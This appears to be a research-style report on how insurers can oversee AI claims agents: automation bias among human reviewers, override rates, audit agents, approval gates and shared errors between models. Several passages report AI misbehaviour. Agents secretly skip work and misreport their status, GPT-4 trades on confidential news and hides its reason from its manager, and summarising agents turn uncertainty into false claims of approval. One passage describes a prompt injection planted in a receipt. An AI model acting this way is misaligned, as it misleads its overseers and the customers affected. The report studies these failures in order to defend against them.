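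In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they did so in only 8 of 23. The study didn't assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, an insurer should expect a similar risk when an agent recommends refusing the dishwasher claim and quotes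 a real exclusion for slow leaks, which doesn't apply because the hose split that afternoon.

Other studies found much less harm. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care doctors wrote treatment plans for 200 scenarios and then saw an AI recommendation. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The advice improved the ratings of 25.5% of plans and lowered those of 3.0%.

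*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is a useful comparison because its AI was rarely wrong, as an insurer would hope its own AI would be. The AI gave the wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist made a harmful error by adopting it. But the pathologists were examining the tissue themselves, which is closer to a claims reviewer reading the claim documents than reading a summary.

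### Whether adding a person beats the AI alone

Most of these studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't. An insurer deciding whether to keep its reviewers also needs to know how the software would do without them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI, and measured differences in standard deviations, which can be compared across tasks. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and trailed by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

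Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The overall pattern is more credible because it matches the earlier result.

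*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised medical trial with a similar result. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Software may already assess simple claims more accurately than people do. *AI-Based Claims Handling*, a working paper from the University of St. Gallen, found that language models assessed simple claims almost perfectly and complex ones with up to 94% accuracy, often better than people did. If an insurer's own tests gave similar results, having a person review every small claim might introduce more errors than it corrected.

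There are two reasons not to conclude that insurers should drop human review. First, average accuracy counts every error equally, whereas an insurer may reasonably accept a few more wrong payments to prevent one wrongful refusal. Second, experiments tend to give the person and the AI the same file, but a claims professional can get information the software never had by phoning Laura about the power cut or sending someone to look at the kitchen floor. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this correlation may have other causes.

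### Why people miss errors

Psychologists explain much of automation bias as a matter of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that people check a machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that, as a result, people both follow wrong advice and miss problems the machine didn't flag. A claims reviewer might investigate every fraud alert properly and still overlook an invoice that should have triggered one.

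Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 food claims, 10 of the 941 payments that the software proposed were wrong, or about one in 94. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each file would encounter an error about once every five hours. Reviewers who miss an error will probably never find out, and will have one more reason to trust the software.

Few experiments reproduce these conditions. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases given to one group contained errors. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on a set of transactions, half of which were fraudulent. People who see that many problems may stay more alert than a claims reviewer would. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one fraud analyst said the experiment was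 much less stressful than real work because there were fewer transactions to review. Another carefully double-checked the software's explanations but expected to speed up after coming to trust them.

The first answer a reviewer sees can also influence their own, an effect known as anchoring. If the software proposes AUD 180 for Laura's food, a reviewer may look for reasons to adjust that figure instead of adding up her list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. The book also cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practices, so behaviour in a short experiment may not last.

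*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, but it does limit how much a reviewer can read. Nobody can check a policy in 30 seconds, let alone in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on each refusal.

Speed targets make the problem worse because disagreeing takes longer. A reviewer who doubts a refusal has to find evidence and perhaps phone the customer, but can close the file at once by accepting it.

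Reviewers may also become less skilled over time. Claims Journal's *The Adjuster’s Year Ahead* (2026) argues that AI is taking over the small, repetitive claims that junior adjusters used to learn on. This is a trade journal's opinion, but the concern is plausible, since experience partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions. There may also be fewer juniors to train. Employment in US claims adjusting fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to official figures reported by TechSpot.

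### Remedies that researchers have tested

An insurer can ask reviewers to decide a claim before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the dermatology doctors answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI gave a different one. Deciding first also takes as long as a full review, so an insurer might reserve it for proposed refusals and reductions.

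Alternatively, the professional can decide and software can check for mistakes afterwards. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested a similar arrangement in real clinics, with an AI tool checking clinicians' work. Doctors who rated the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it.

Insurers could also show reviewers the relevant evidence without a verdict. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. For Laura's claim, an insurer could highlight the policy limit and the matching items on her list, and leave the reviewer to work out the payment.

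Explanations are less reliable and can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the exact policy clause makes checking easy, but a confidently worded paragraph about why the claim fails may only make the recommendation more persuasive. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice.

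Warnings about particular cases have measurably helped reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average score from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. A green rating could also make reviewers less careful if all the models had missed the same error.

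The evidence on training is weaker. The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course didn't protect them from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the course. Claims professionals would probably learn more from practising on files like their own, including some where the software was wrong.

### Remedies without a measured effect

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose giving people AI advice with deliberate mistakes to see whether they notice, but don't report a trial of these drills. In the food claims example, adding ten planted errors to the 941 proposed payments would raise the error rate from one in 94 files to about one in 48, which might also keep reviewers more alert. The insurer would have to ensure that no planted error reached a real customer.

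Requiring written reasons could force a reviewer to think about the file. Claims Journal recommends that adjusters who override the software record what they reviewed and why they disagreed, so that the decision holds up in a lawsuit. But if only overrides need reasons, disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing. An insurer could avoid this by requiring reviewers to write a one-sentence reason for every claim they refuse, even when the software recommended refusal, and to name the document that supports it.

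A minimum review time would stop reviewers from approving files in bulk, but it wouldn't ensure that they read them, because they could do something else while they wait. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without one, and still followed many wrong suggestions.

### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change. It doesn't measure how many errors they miss. Suppose the reviewers at each of two insurers change 2 recommendations out of 1,000, an override rate of 0.2%. At the first insurer the software made 2 mistakes, and the reviewers caught both. At the second it made 29, and they missed 27.

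A higher rate isn't necessarily better. The table shows what three reviewers might do with the 1,000 food claims, 29 of which the software gets wrong.

| Reviewer | Recommendations changed | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Changes the right 29 | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes 29 at random | 29 | about 1 | about 28 | about 56 |

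The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but the third leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the reviewer who approves everything.

Real overrides can be nearly this bad. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 where they then accepted its answer, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

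An override rate may also reflect the reviewer's habits more than the software's quality. The caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and there was no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy. An insurer that installed worse software might therefore see no change in its override rate.

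*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. For claims, an insurer would need to know at least the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct and the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. It should calculate both separately for payments and refusals, because a team could be good at stopping overpayments and poor at catching wrongful refusals.

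The insurer can get the first figure from planted errors and the second from blind re-reviews of a random sample. It could also hide the recommendation from reviewers on a random set of files. If reviewers refused a much smaller share of valid claims on those files than on the others, the recommendations would be causing some of their mistakes.

These tests need a reasonable number of planted errors. If a team catches 30 of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. That range is narrow enough to show that the team misses a lot, but if each reviewer has seen only five of the errors, the results are too imprecise to rank individuals.

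The value of human review also depends on the catch rate. The earlier example assumed that reviewers would rescue all 19 valid claims among the 59 proposed refusals, at a cost of about AUD 47 each. If they resisted wrong recommendations only as often as the dermatology doctors did, they would rescue about 12, at AUD 74 each. If they resisted only as often as those doctors did when a citation seemed to support the mistake, they would rescue about seven, at AUD 126 each. Even then, each rescue would cost about half of the AUD 250 owed to the customer, but 12 people with valid claims would still get nothing.

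## What an audit agent does between the other agents and the person

A claims professional who reads only an audit agent's summary can correct a mistake only if something in the summary points to it. Whether anything does depends on what the agent did before writing the summary, and the word "audit" doesn't make that clear. Allianz says that Nemo's audit agent "reviews the process" and writes up the other agents' decisions. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, an outside account, makes a different claim, that the same summary creates a "complete audit trail".

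"Audit" can refer to at least four jobs: keeping the log, checking that the other agents completed their steps and that their findings agree, looking for substantive errors, and writing the summary. An insurer can give all four to one agent or split them among several. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) proposes a reinsurance design in which one agent keeps the log, another cross-checks the findings and a third decides when a person must step in.

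An honest claim whose date looks wrong shows how the jobs differ. Suppose a storm cuts the power to Laura's home at 5 pm on 4 February, and she claims AUD 250 for spoiled food. The weather agent looks up the rainfall for 4 February and finds none. The storm's rain appears under 5 February because the figure for that day covers the 24 hours from 9 am on 4 February, as the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *About Climate Extremes Tables* explains.

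The weather agent therefore reports no storm on the date of the loss. The coverage agent reports that the policy covers food spoiled in severe weather, the payout agent calculates AUD 250, and the system proposes to refuse the claim. Allianz doesn't say which weather record Nemo uses, so this is only an illustration.

### Keeping the trace

The trace of Laura's claim would include her form, the weather agent's query, the rainfall figure it received and each agent's report. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, records which model ran, the exact prompt it received, any plan it made, the tools it chose, what it sent them and what they returned.

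Ordinary software can keep this record by copying every message that passes between the agents and other systems. It's a better choice than a language model, which could leave things out or invent them if it wrote the record from memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends protecting logs against tampering. It also makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping records consistent when several agents work together.

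The trace lets a claims professional see that the weather agent searched only 4 February. But it contains no warning that this was a mistake, so the professional has to suspect an error and look for it.

On January 9, 2026, Allianz and Anthropic announced logging systems that would keep a trace including the rationale for each decision, but they didn't say in the announcement whether Nemo will use them. Such a trace will be more useful if it stores the data itself and not just the name of the source. The weather bureau doesn't fully check its real-time reports until months later and regularly updates its recent tables, so an examiner who looked up the rainfall a year after Laura's claim might see a different figure from the one the agent used.

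A language model can give a sensible reason for an answer it reached in some other way, so the logged queries and results are better evidence of what happened than the logged rationale.

### Checking the steps and comparing the findings

To check the process, a program needs the trace, a list of required steps and rules about which findings conflict. Ordinary software can do most of this checking. *Clarus* (2026), a system for coordinating AI research agents, uses fixed rules to confirm that a step ran, that its output isn't empty and that its references to evidence are complete. A language model then judges whether the output achieves the task's goal. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) describes a similar check for missing evidence and for work that agents have closed without support.

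These checks are useful because agents don't always do the work they report. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on agents that translate mathematics into a form computers can verify, warns that an agent working alone may secretly skip work and not report its true status.

On Laura's claim, the check would confirm that every agent ran and flag that the file contains both a payout of AUD 250 and a finding that there was no storm. Fixed rules can spot this conflict if the agents report their findings in set fields. If the agents write in ordinary prose, a language model may have to recognise that "no matching event" contradicts Laura's description of a storm.

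The professional now knows that something needs resolving but not who is right. Agreement between the agents can also mislead. If the fraud agent had read the weather agent's report and marked Laura's date as suspicious, two findings would have supported the refusal, but both would have relied on the same search.

### Looking for errors in substance

Finding the actual mistake takes the original documents and some knowledge of how to read them. The program would need Laura's form, her policy, the rainfall figures for the surrounding days and the bureau's explanation of its dates. A record of power cuts from the electricity company would help even more.

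A programmer who knew about the 9 am cut-off could write a fixed rule that always searched both days, which would be cheaper and more dependable than running a language model each time. Fixed rules can also recheck the arithmetic and the policy limit, but they catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated. A language model might identify the problem from the bureau's explanation without such a rule, though it might also miss it.

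A deeper mistake could be looking up rainfall at all. Suncorp's *Food and medication spoilage* describes cover that applies when the public electricity supply fails to reach the insured address, subject to some exclusions. A customer with that policy doesn't need to prove there was a storm. According to the comparison site Finder, though, some insurers may require a weather bureau record of lightning in the area at the time. An audit agent that confirmed only that the weather agent had copied the rainfall figure correctly would miss the mistake under either policy.

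This job saves the professional the most work when it succeeds, because they get a likely explanation for the conflict and can confirm it by looking at one table.

### Writing the summary

The summary can draw on everything the other three jobs produce. Ordinary software could fill in a template with the amount claimed, each agent's finding and links to the evidence. A language model is better at explaining how the findings fit together, but it can also make a disputed file sound settled.

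An audit agent could summarize Laura's claim by reporting that the weather agent found no severe weather on the date of loss and that the system recommends refusal. It could instead report that the rain is recorded under the following day, that this day's figure includes the evening of Laura's power cut, and that no agent checked for an outage. Both summaries would be accurate, but only the second would give the professional a reason to doubt the recommendation.

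*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) tests for this kind of omission in teams of medical agents. An auditor checks whether the lead agent suppressed a minority view, deferred too much to authority or ignored a contradiction when combining the others' opinions. An insurer could run the same tests on its claim summaries, preferably with a different program from the one that wrote them.

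### The approval gate

None of these jobs can stop a payment. An approval gate does that by letting agents prepare a payment without giving them permission to release it. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes how to build one. AWS sells the tools involved, and its examples concern American food stamps, but the same mechanism could handle Laura's AUD 250:

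1. The payout agent asks the payment system to send the money to Laura's account.
2. A gateway between the agent and the payment system compares the request with written rules, finds that no one has approved it, and blocks it.
3. The workflow pauses until a claims professional signs in and approves that amount for that account.
4. The gateway confirms that the professional has enough authority and lets the payment through.

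In AWS's rule language, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. For example, one rule lets an agent approve a routine food stamp renewal if the confidence score is at least 0.92 and the household's income hasn't changed. Another forbids the agent from doing so if income has changed, whatever the score, so the case goes to a caseworker.

The gate has to be outside the agents because a language model can't be trusted to enforce its own limits, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues. It can make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in a document. If a fraudster uploaded a receipt containing the words "approve AUD 490 immediately", an agent might obey, but the gateway would still block the payment. Compliance staff can change the rules without editing the agents' code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon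 Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

A gate can only apply its rules to the facts it receives, so if the software that checks a household's income misses a change, the rule about changed income never applies. AWS distinguishes details from a signed login record, which a model can't alter, from details that the model supplies itself. The gate should therefore take the professional's identity from the login system, and never from an agent's message that somebody has approved the claim.

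The rules can also be wrong. AWS gives an example in which a new condition looks like an extra restriction but lets more orders through. The gateway controls only the requests that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the payment system could bypass it.

A gate on payments also doesn't prevent a wrongful refusal, because refusing Laura's claim doesn't require a payment. The insurer would need a second gate on sending refusal letters and closing files. Even then, the gates would show only that a professional approved the decision. AWS itself warns that relying mainly on human approval can lead to "approval fatigue", which is the same problem as the quick signature.

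### How ordinary auditors work

Accountants use "audit" in a stricter sense. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents as generally more reliable than copies. Auditors may question a company's staff, but the answers alone aren't enough to show that one of the company's controls works.

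An audit agent that reads only the other agents' reports is in effect only questioning the staff. The standard also describes reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure. On Laura's claim, that would mean searching the weather record again, using the original form. If two pieces of evidence conflict, an auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. An audit agent that followed this rule would have to work to resolve the mismatch in dates before passing on the refusal.

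The directive reproduced in EIOPA's *Internal audit* also requires European insurers to have an internal audit function that is independent of day-to-day operations and reports to the company's governing body. A related regulation, *Internal audit function*, generally bars internal auditors from taking responsibility for any other function. An agent that works on every claim and reports to the claims team is part of operations, even if it is called an audit agent, so the insurer's internal auditors should test it along with the other agents.

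### Degrees of independence

The least independent audit agent uses the same model and inputs as the other agents. It can still catch slips, such as a skipped line on a receipt, because a model doesn't always repeat them. But if the model tends to wrongly treat a weather bureau's day as running from midnight to midnight, it will probably make the same error when it checks the work.

An audit agent that uses a different model may still repeat the other agents' mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did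 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An insurer that replaces both models with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the models could share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Changing the type of AI may not solve this either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models used as graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

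Access to the source documents may matter more than the choice of model. If an audit agent sees only the sentence "no storm on 4 February", even an excellent model can't discover that the source lists the rain under the next day. In Vaccaro and colleagues' automated review of experiments, one agent rechecked samples of the other agents' decisions. When it rechecked which papers met the review's criteria, it disagreed only about papers whose full text it couldn't open. Those disagreements reflected the auditor's lack of access, and not necessarily errors by the other agents.

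An insurer can have a separate team or an outside firm build and run the audit agent. The team that built the claims agents may want to show that they work, and can make an audit agent look good by telling it to ignore minor conflicts. An outside firm has less reason to do that, although it may still want to please its customer. Even a commercially independent auditor would share the blind spots of the insurer's language model if it were built on the same one.

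### What shared errors cost

In the earlier example of 1,000 food claims, the software makes 29 wrong recommendations. An audit agent that catches 70% of errors would find about 20 of them. But suppose 60% of the errors come from misunderstandings that the audit agent shares and so can't detect. That leaves 11 or 12 errors it could catch, and at the same 70% rate it would find about eight.

| Share of errors the audit agent can't see | Errors found | Errors missed |
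|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 |
| 30% | 14 | 15 |
| 60% | 8 | 21 |
| 90% | 2 | 27 |

The 60% is an assumption. It isn't the same as the 60% in the multiple-choice study, which counted only questions that both models got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

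Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 5 of every 1,000 false statements. If the less accurate model accepts every false statement that the more accurate one does, both will accept 50. Two pairs of models with the same error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how many false statements both models accept.

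Gorbett and colleagues measured this in 15 openly available models, mostly with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity as they judged statements true or false. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% for the same family to 8.9% for different families, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

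On average, disagreement between two models exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate one's errors, depending on the classifier. At that rate, an audit agent would find 11 or 12 of the 29 wrong recommendations. This estimate is rough because judging short statements is much simpler than checking a claim. It also assumes both models judge the same material, so an audit agent that could open the outage record might do better.

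The audit agent will also flag some correct recommendations. If it flagged 5% of the 971 correct ones, the professional would receive about 49 false alarms. About two in seven flags would be justified if the agent also caught 20 real errors, but only about one in seven if it caught eight. At the lower rate, a busy professional might start to dismiss the flags.

When an insurer tests the audit agent, it could easily overlook errors that the agent shares with the other agents. Suppose the insurer alters the amounts on 100 receipts and the audit agent catches 70 of the changes. This shows how well the agent detects altered receipts, but not whether the agent would misread the weather bureau's dates in the same way as the others. To measure that, the insurer should also test the audit agent on real mistakes by its claims agents, which it can collect from successful complaints and from professionals'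 blind re-reviews of past claims.

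## How reliable audit agents and their summaries are

In one published test, AI auditors built on two models flagged all 44 records in which other agents had broken a company rule. In another, two AI reviews of the same documents together missed more than 40% of the errors the researcher had planted. Results vary this much depending on the model, the documents it can open and how precise its instructions are about what to check. There appears to be no public test of an audit agent on insurance claims, so most of the evidence comes from simulated offices, software, medicine and finance.

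### Auditors that read other agents' records

The test closest to Nemo's design took place in simulated offices. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents, each with a separate role, handle customer payments, discounts, contract reviews and requests for confidential data. A team could break a rule even when every agent followed its own instructions. For example, several customer service agents might each give the same customer a permitted payment, and the total might exceed the company's cap.

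The researchers then gave an auditor agent the records of 100 runs. The team had broken the rule under test in 44 of them. The auditor could open the company's policies and source documents, including any the team had ignored. It had to report each finding in a fixed format, stating which rule the team broke and how, and citing the steps in the record that proved it. For comparison, the researchers gave one model a short prompt that asked for an audit in free text.

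| Model and report format | Failures flagged (of 44) | Other records with a finding (of 56) | Findings whose citations led to real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, structured | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, structured | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, structured | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, structured | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

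GPT-5.6 Sol flagged almost as many failures with the short prompt as with the full procedure. Detection depended more on the model, since Grok 4.20 Reasoning missed more than half of the failures with the full procedure. The structured format mainly made GPT-5.6 Sol's findings easier for a person to check. A cited step may exist without proving the finding, but the citation shows the reviewer where to look.

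A score of 44 out of 44 is also fairly easy to reach, because an auditor that reported a problem in every record would have flagged all 44 failures too. GPT-5.6 Sol reported problems in 33 of the 56 other records, though some of these extra findings were probably real. In a later round of 100 runs, the researchers classed 28 of 30 unexpected findings as related risks or operational failures and two as unproven leads.

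At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the auditor would flag something in about 570 of the 971 correct recommendations in the food claims example, and a claims team would still have to read every flag. An insurer could reduce that number by asking the auditor to report only faults that might change the payout.

### Sending work back

An audit agent that runs last, as Nemo's does, can report a mistake but may run too late for the other agents to fix it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* tests iCORE-Audit, an auditor that intervenes during the work. It tracks what the agents still have to do, links each finished item to the evidence for it, and returns unsupported work for correction. The alternatives it was compared with included a plain language-model judge that read the log of the run.

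In the runs with real language models, teams under iCORE-Audit scored 0.67 out of 1 for getting the required work right. Four simpler arrangements, including the plain judge, scored at most 0.50. When the same method monitored the work but couldn't send it back, the score was 0.36, so the benefit seems to have come from the corrections.

An insurer can't apply these numbers to claims, because each arrangement had only 18 of these runs and the agents used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to choose from a limited set of options. The researchers had also defined in advance what counted as evidence. Returning work to an agent is still a useful idea. On Laura's food claim, an audit agent could tell the weather agent to check the following day's weather too, before any recommendation reached a person.

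### Specific questions and open searches

Models check other agents' work well when someone has already written down what to look for. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a piece of AI work met one stated requirement, and compared the answers with human labels on 2,458 checks in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7%, about the same as the human reference score of 94.5%. On records of coding work, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 did best with 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. The scores give equal weight to met and unmet requirements, so a model couldn't do well by always answering yes.

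One such question is whether the weather agent searched the day after the loss, but somebody has to think to ask it.

Models do worse when they have to search for errors without such a list. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%.

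Mixing models wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the model that had written the material. Song matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, which may have missed some correct findings that used different words.

### Faults that people had missed

Ordinary software can catch mistakes that both people and language models overlook. *Beyond LLM Judge* combines model reviewers with software that tries numbers in each mathematical formula and tests whether a statement is empty. On a set of 471 formulas, 4.8% of those that passed all the checks were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those passed by GPT-5.5 alone and 31.0% of those passed by Opus 4.6 alone. However, the combined method also wrongly flagged 45.1% of the correct formulas, compared with 17.6%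 for GPT-5.5.

Experts reviewed the flags and confirmed 63 defects in statements labelled correct in two existing collections, and 205 more in a third, unlabelled collection. In one case, every language model accepted a false formula that the software disproved with a simple counterexample.

An auditor agent then fixed the easy problems and left the hard ones to experts. The researchers say this significantly reduced the experts' work, but they don't give a figure. Insurers might benefit less from such software because processing a claim involves less calculation. An insurer can't calculate, for example, whether a dishwasher hose split suddenly or leaked for months.

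### Errors that models share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows how often a second model can repeat the first one's mistakes. On the items where Jev, a specialised grading model, was most confidently wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. The rate would have been 50.3% if their errors were unrelated to Jev's. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

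The grading standard may explain part of this. Many of the items were essays and chatbot replies that people had rated, perhaps by unwritten conventions the models couldn't know. A misread policy limit is a clearer mistake, so models checking claims might share fewer errors.

Models also tend to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a model accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 50% of its own at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

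*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 openly available models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when these came from another source. Presenting the work to the audit agent as someone else's may not solve this, because the models in *Verification Mirage* already didn't know whose answers they were checking. In Song's experiment, a fresh session made no significant difference to how well a model reviewed its own work. Using a different, equally capable model looks safer, even though it will make some of the same errors.

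AI reviewers can also be swayed by who holds an opinion. In one *EAIR* simulation, agents investigated a fault that the company itself had caused. When an intern falsely blamed an outside supplier, the agents publicly repeated the claim in 1.7% of runs. When a vice-president with power over the agents made the same claim, they repeated it in 20.0% of runs and opened fewer of the records. An insurer should therefore avoid telling its audit agent that a manager already supports a refusal.

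### Summaries that turn doubt into fact

Ma and colleagues also measured how information changes as agents summarise it for one another. In their simulation, news of a possible discount passed through a summary, a customer database and a sales forecast before an agent emailed the customer. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hadn't approved it. A later summary didn't mention that the committee's approval was missing, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the agent told the customer that the discount was approved.

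The first summary misstated the decision in only 3 of 146 cases, but it misstated how firm the information was in 137 and the open issues in 27. By the next step, 43 of 150 database entries were wrong about the decision. Agents later corrected many of these errors, but 38 of 150 customers still received an email that was wrong about whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Wrong emails ranged from 1 in 15 runs with Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2. These figures are approximate because a language model did the grading wherever it depended on meaning.

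The same thing happened outside the simulations. When the researchers ran their auditor on 100 records from other teams' agent systems, it repeatedly found later agents treating an earlier agent's doubt or error as fact.

A summary that leaves out an agent's uncertainty could change the outcome of a claim. Suppose an agent examines a photograph of the kitchen floor and reports that the dark boards might indicate a slow leak. If the audit agent writes "cause: slow leak", the claims professional has little reason to phone the plumber. An insurer could require the summary to include separate fields for how certain each finding is and what nobody has checked. Software could then compare the stated certainty with the original agent's report.

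### Reasons that didn't drive the decision

Even an accurate summary can repeat a reason that had little to do with an agent's recommendation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader and learned confidential news that it couldn't legally use. It usually traded on the news anyway, and then rarely admitted to its manager why. In another study, models classified financial data, but the inputs they said had mattered didn't match the ones that had driven their answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experimenters deliberately put it under pressure, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a claims agent would mislead. The second study is more worrying because it involved ordinary tasks.

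An insurer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If an agent recommends refusing a claim because the customer reported it late, staff can enter an earlier reporting date and run the claim again. If the agent still recommends refusal, late notice wasn't the whole explanation. Staff would need to repeat the test several times, because the survey cites research in which leading models were only 50% to 96% repeatable on identical inputs.

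### A design that sends the reviewer to the records

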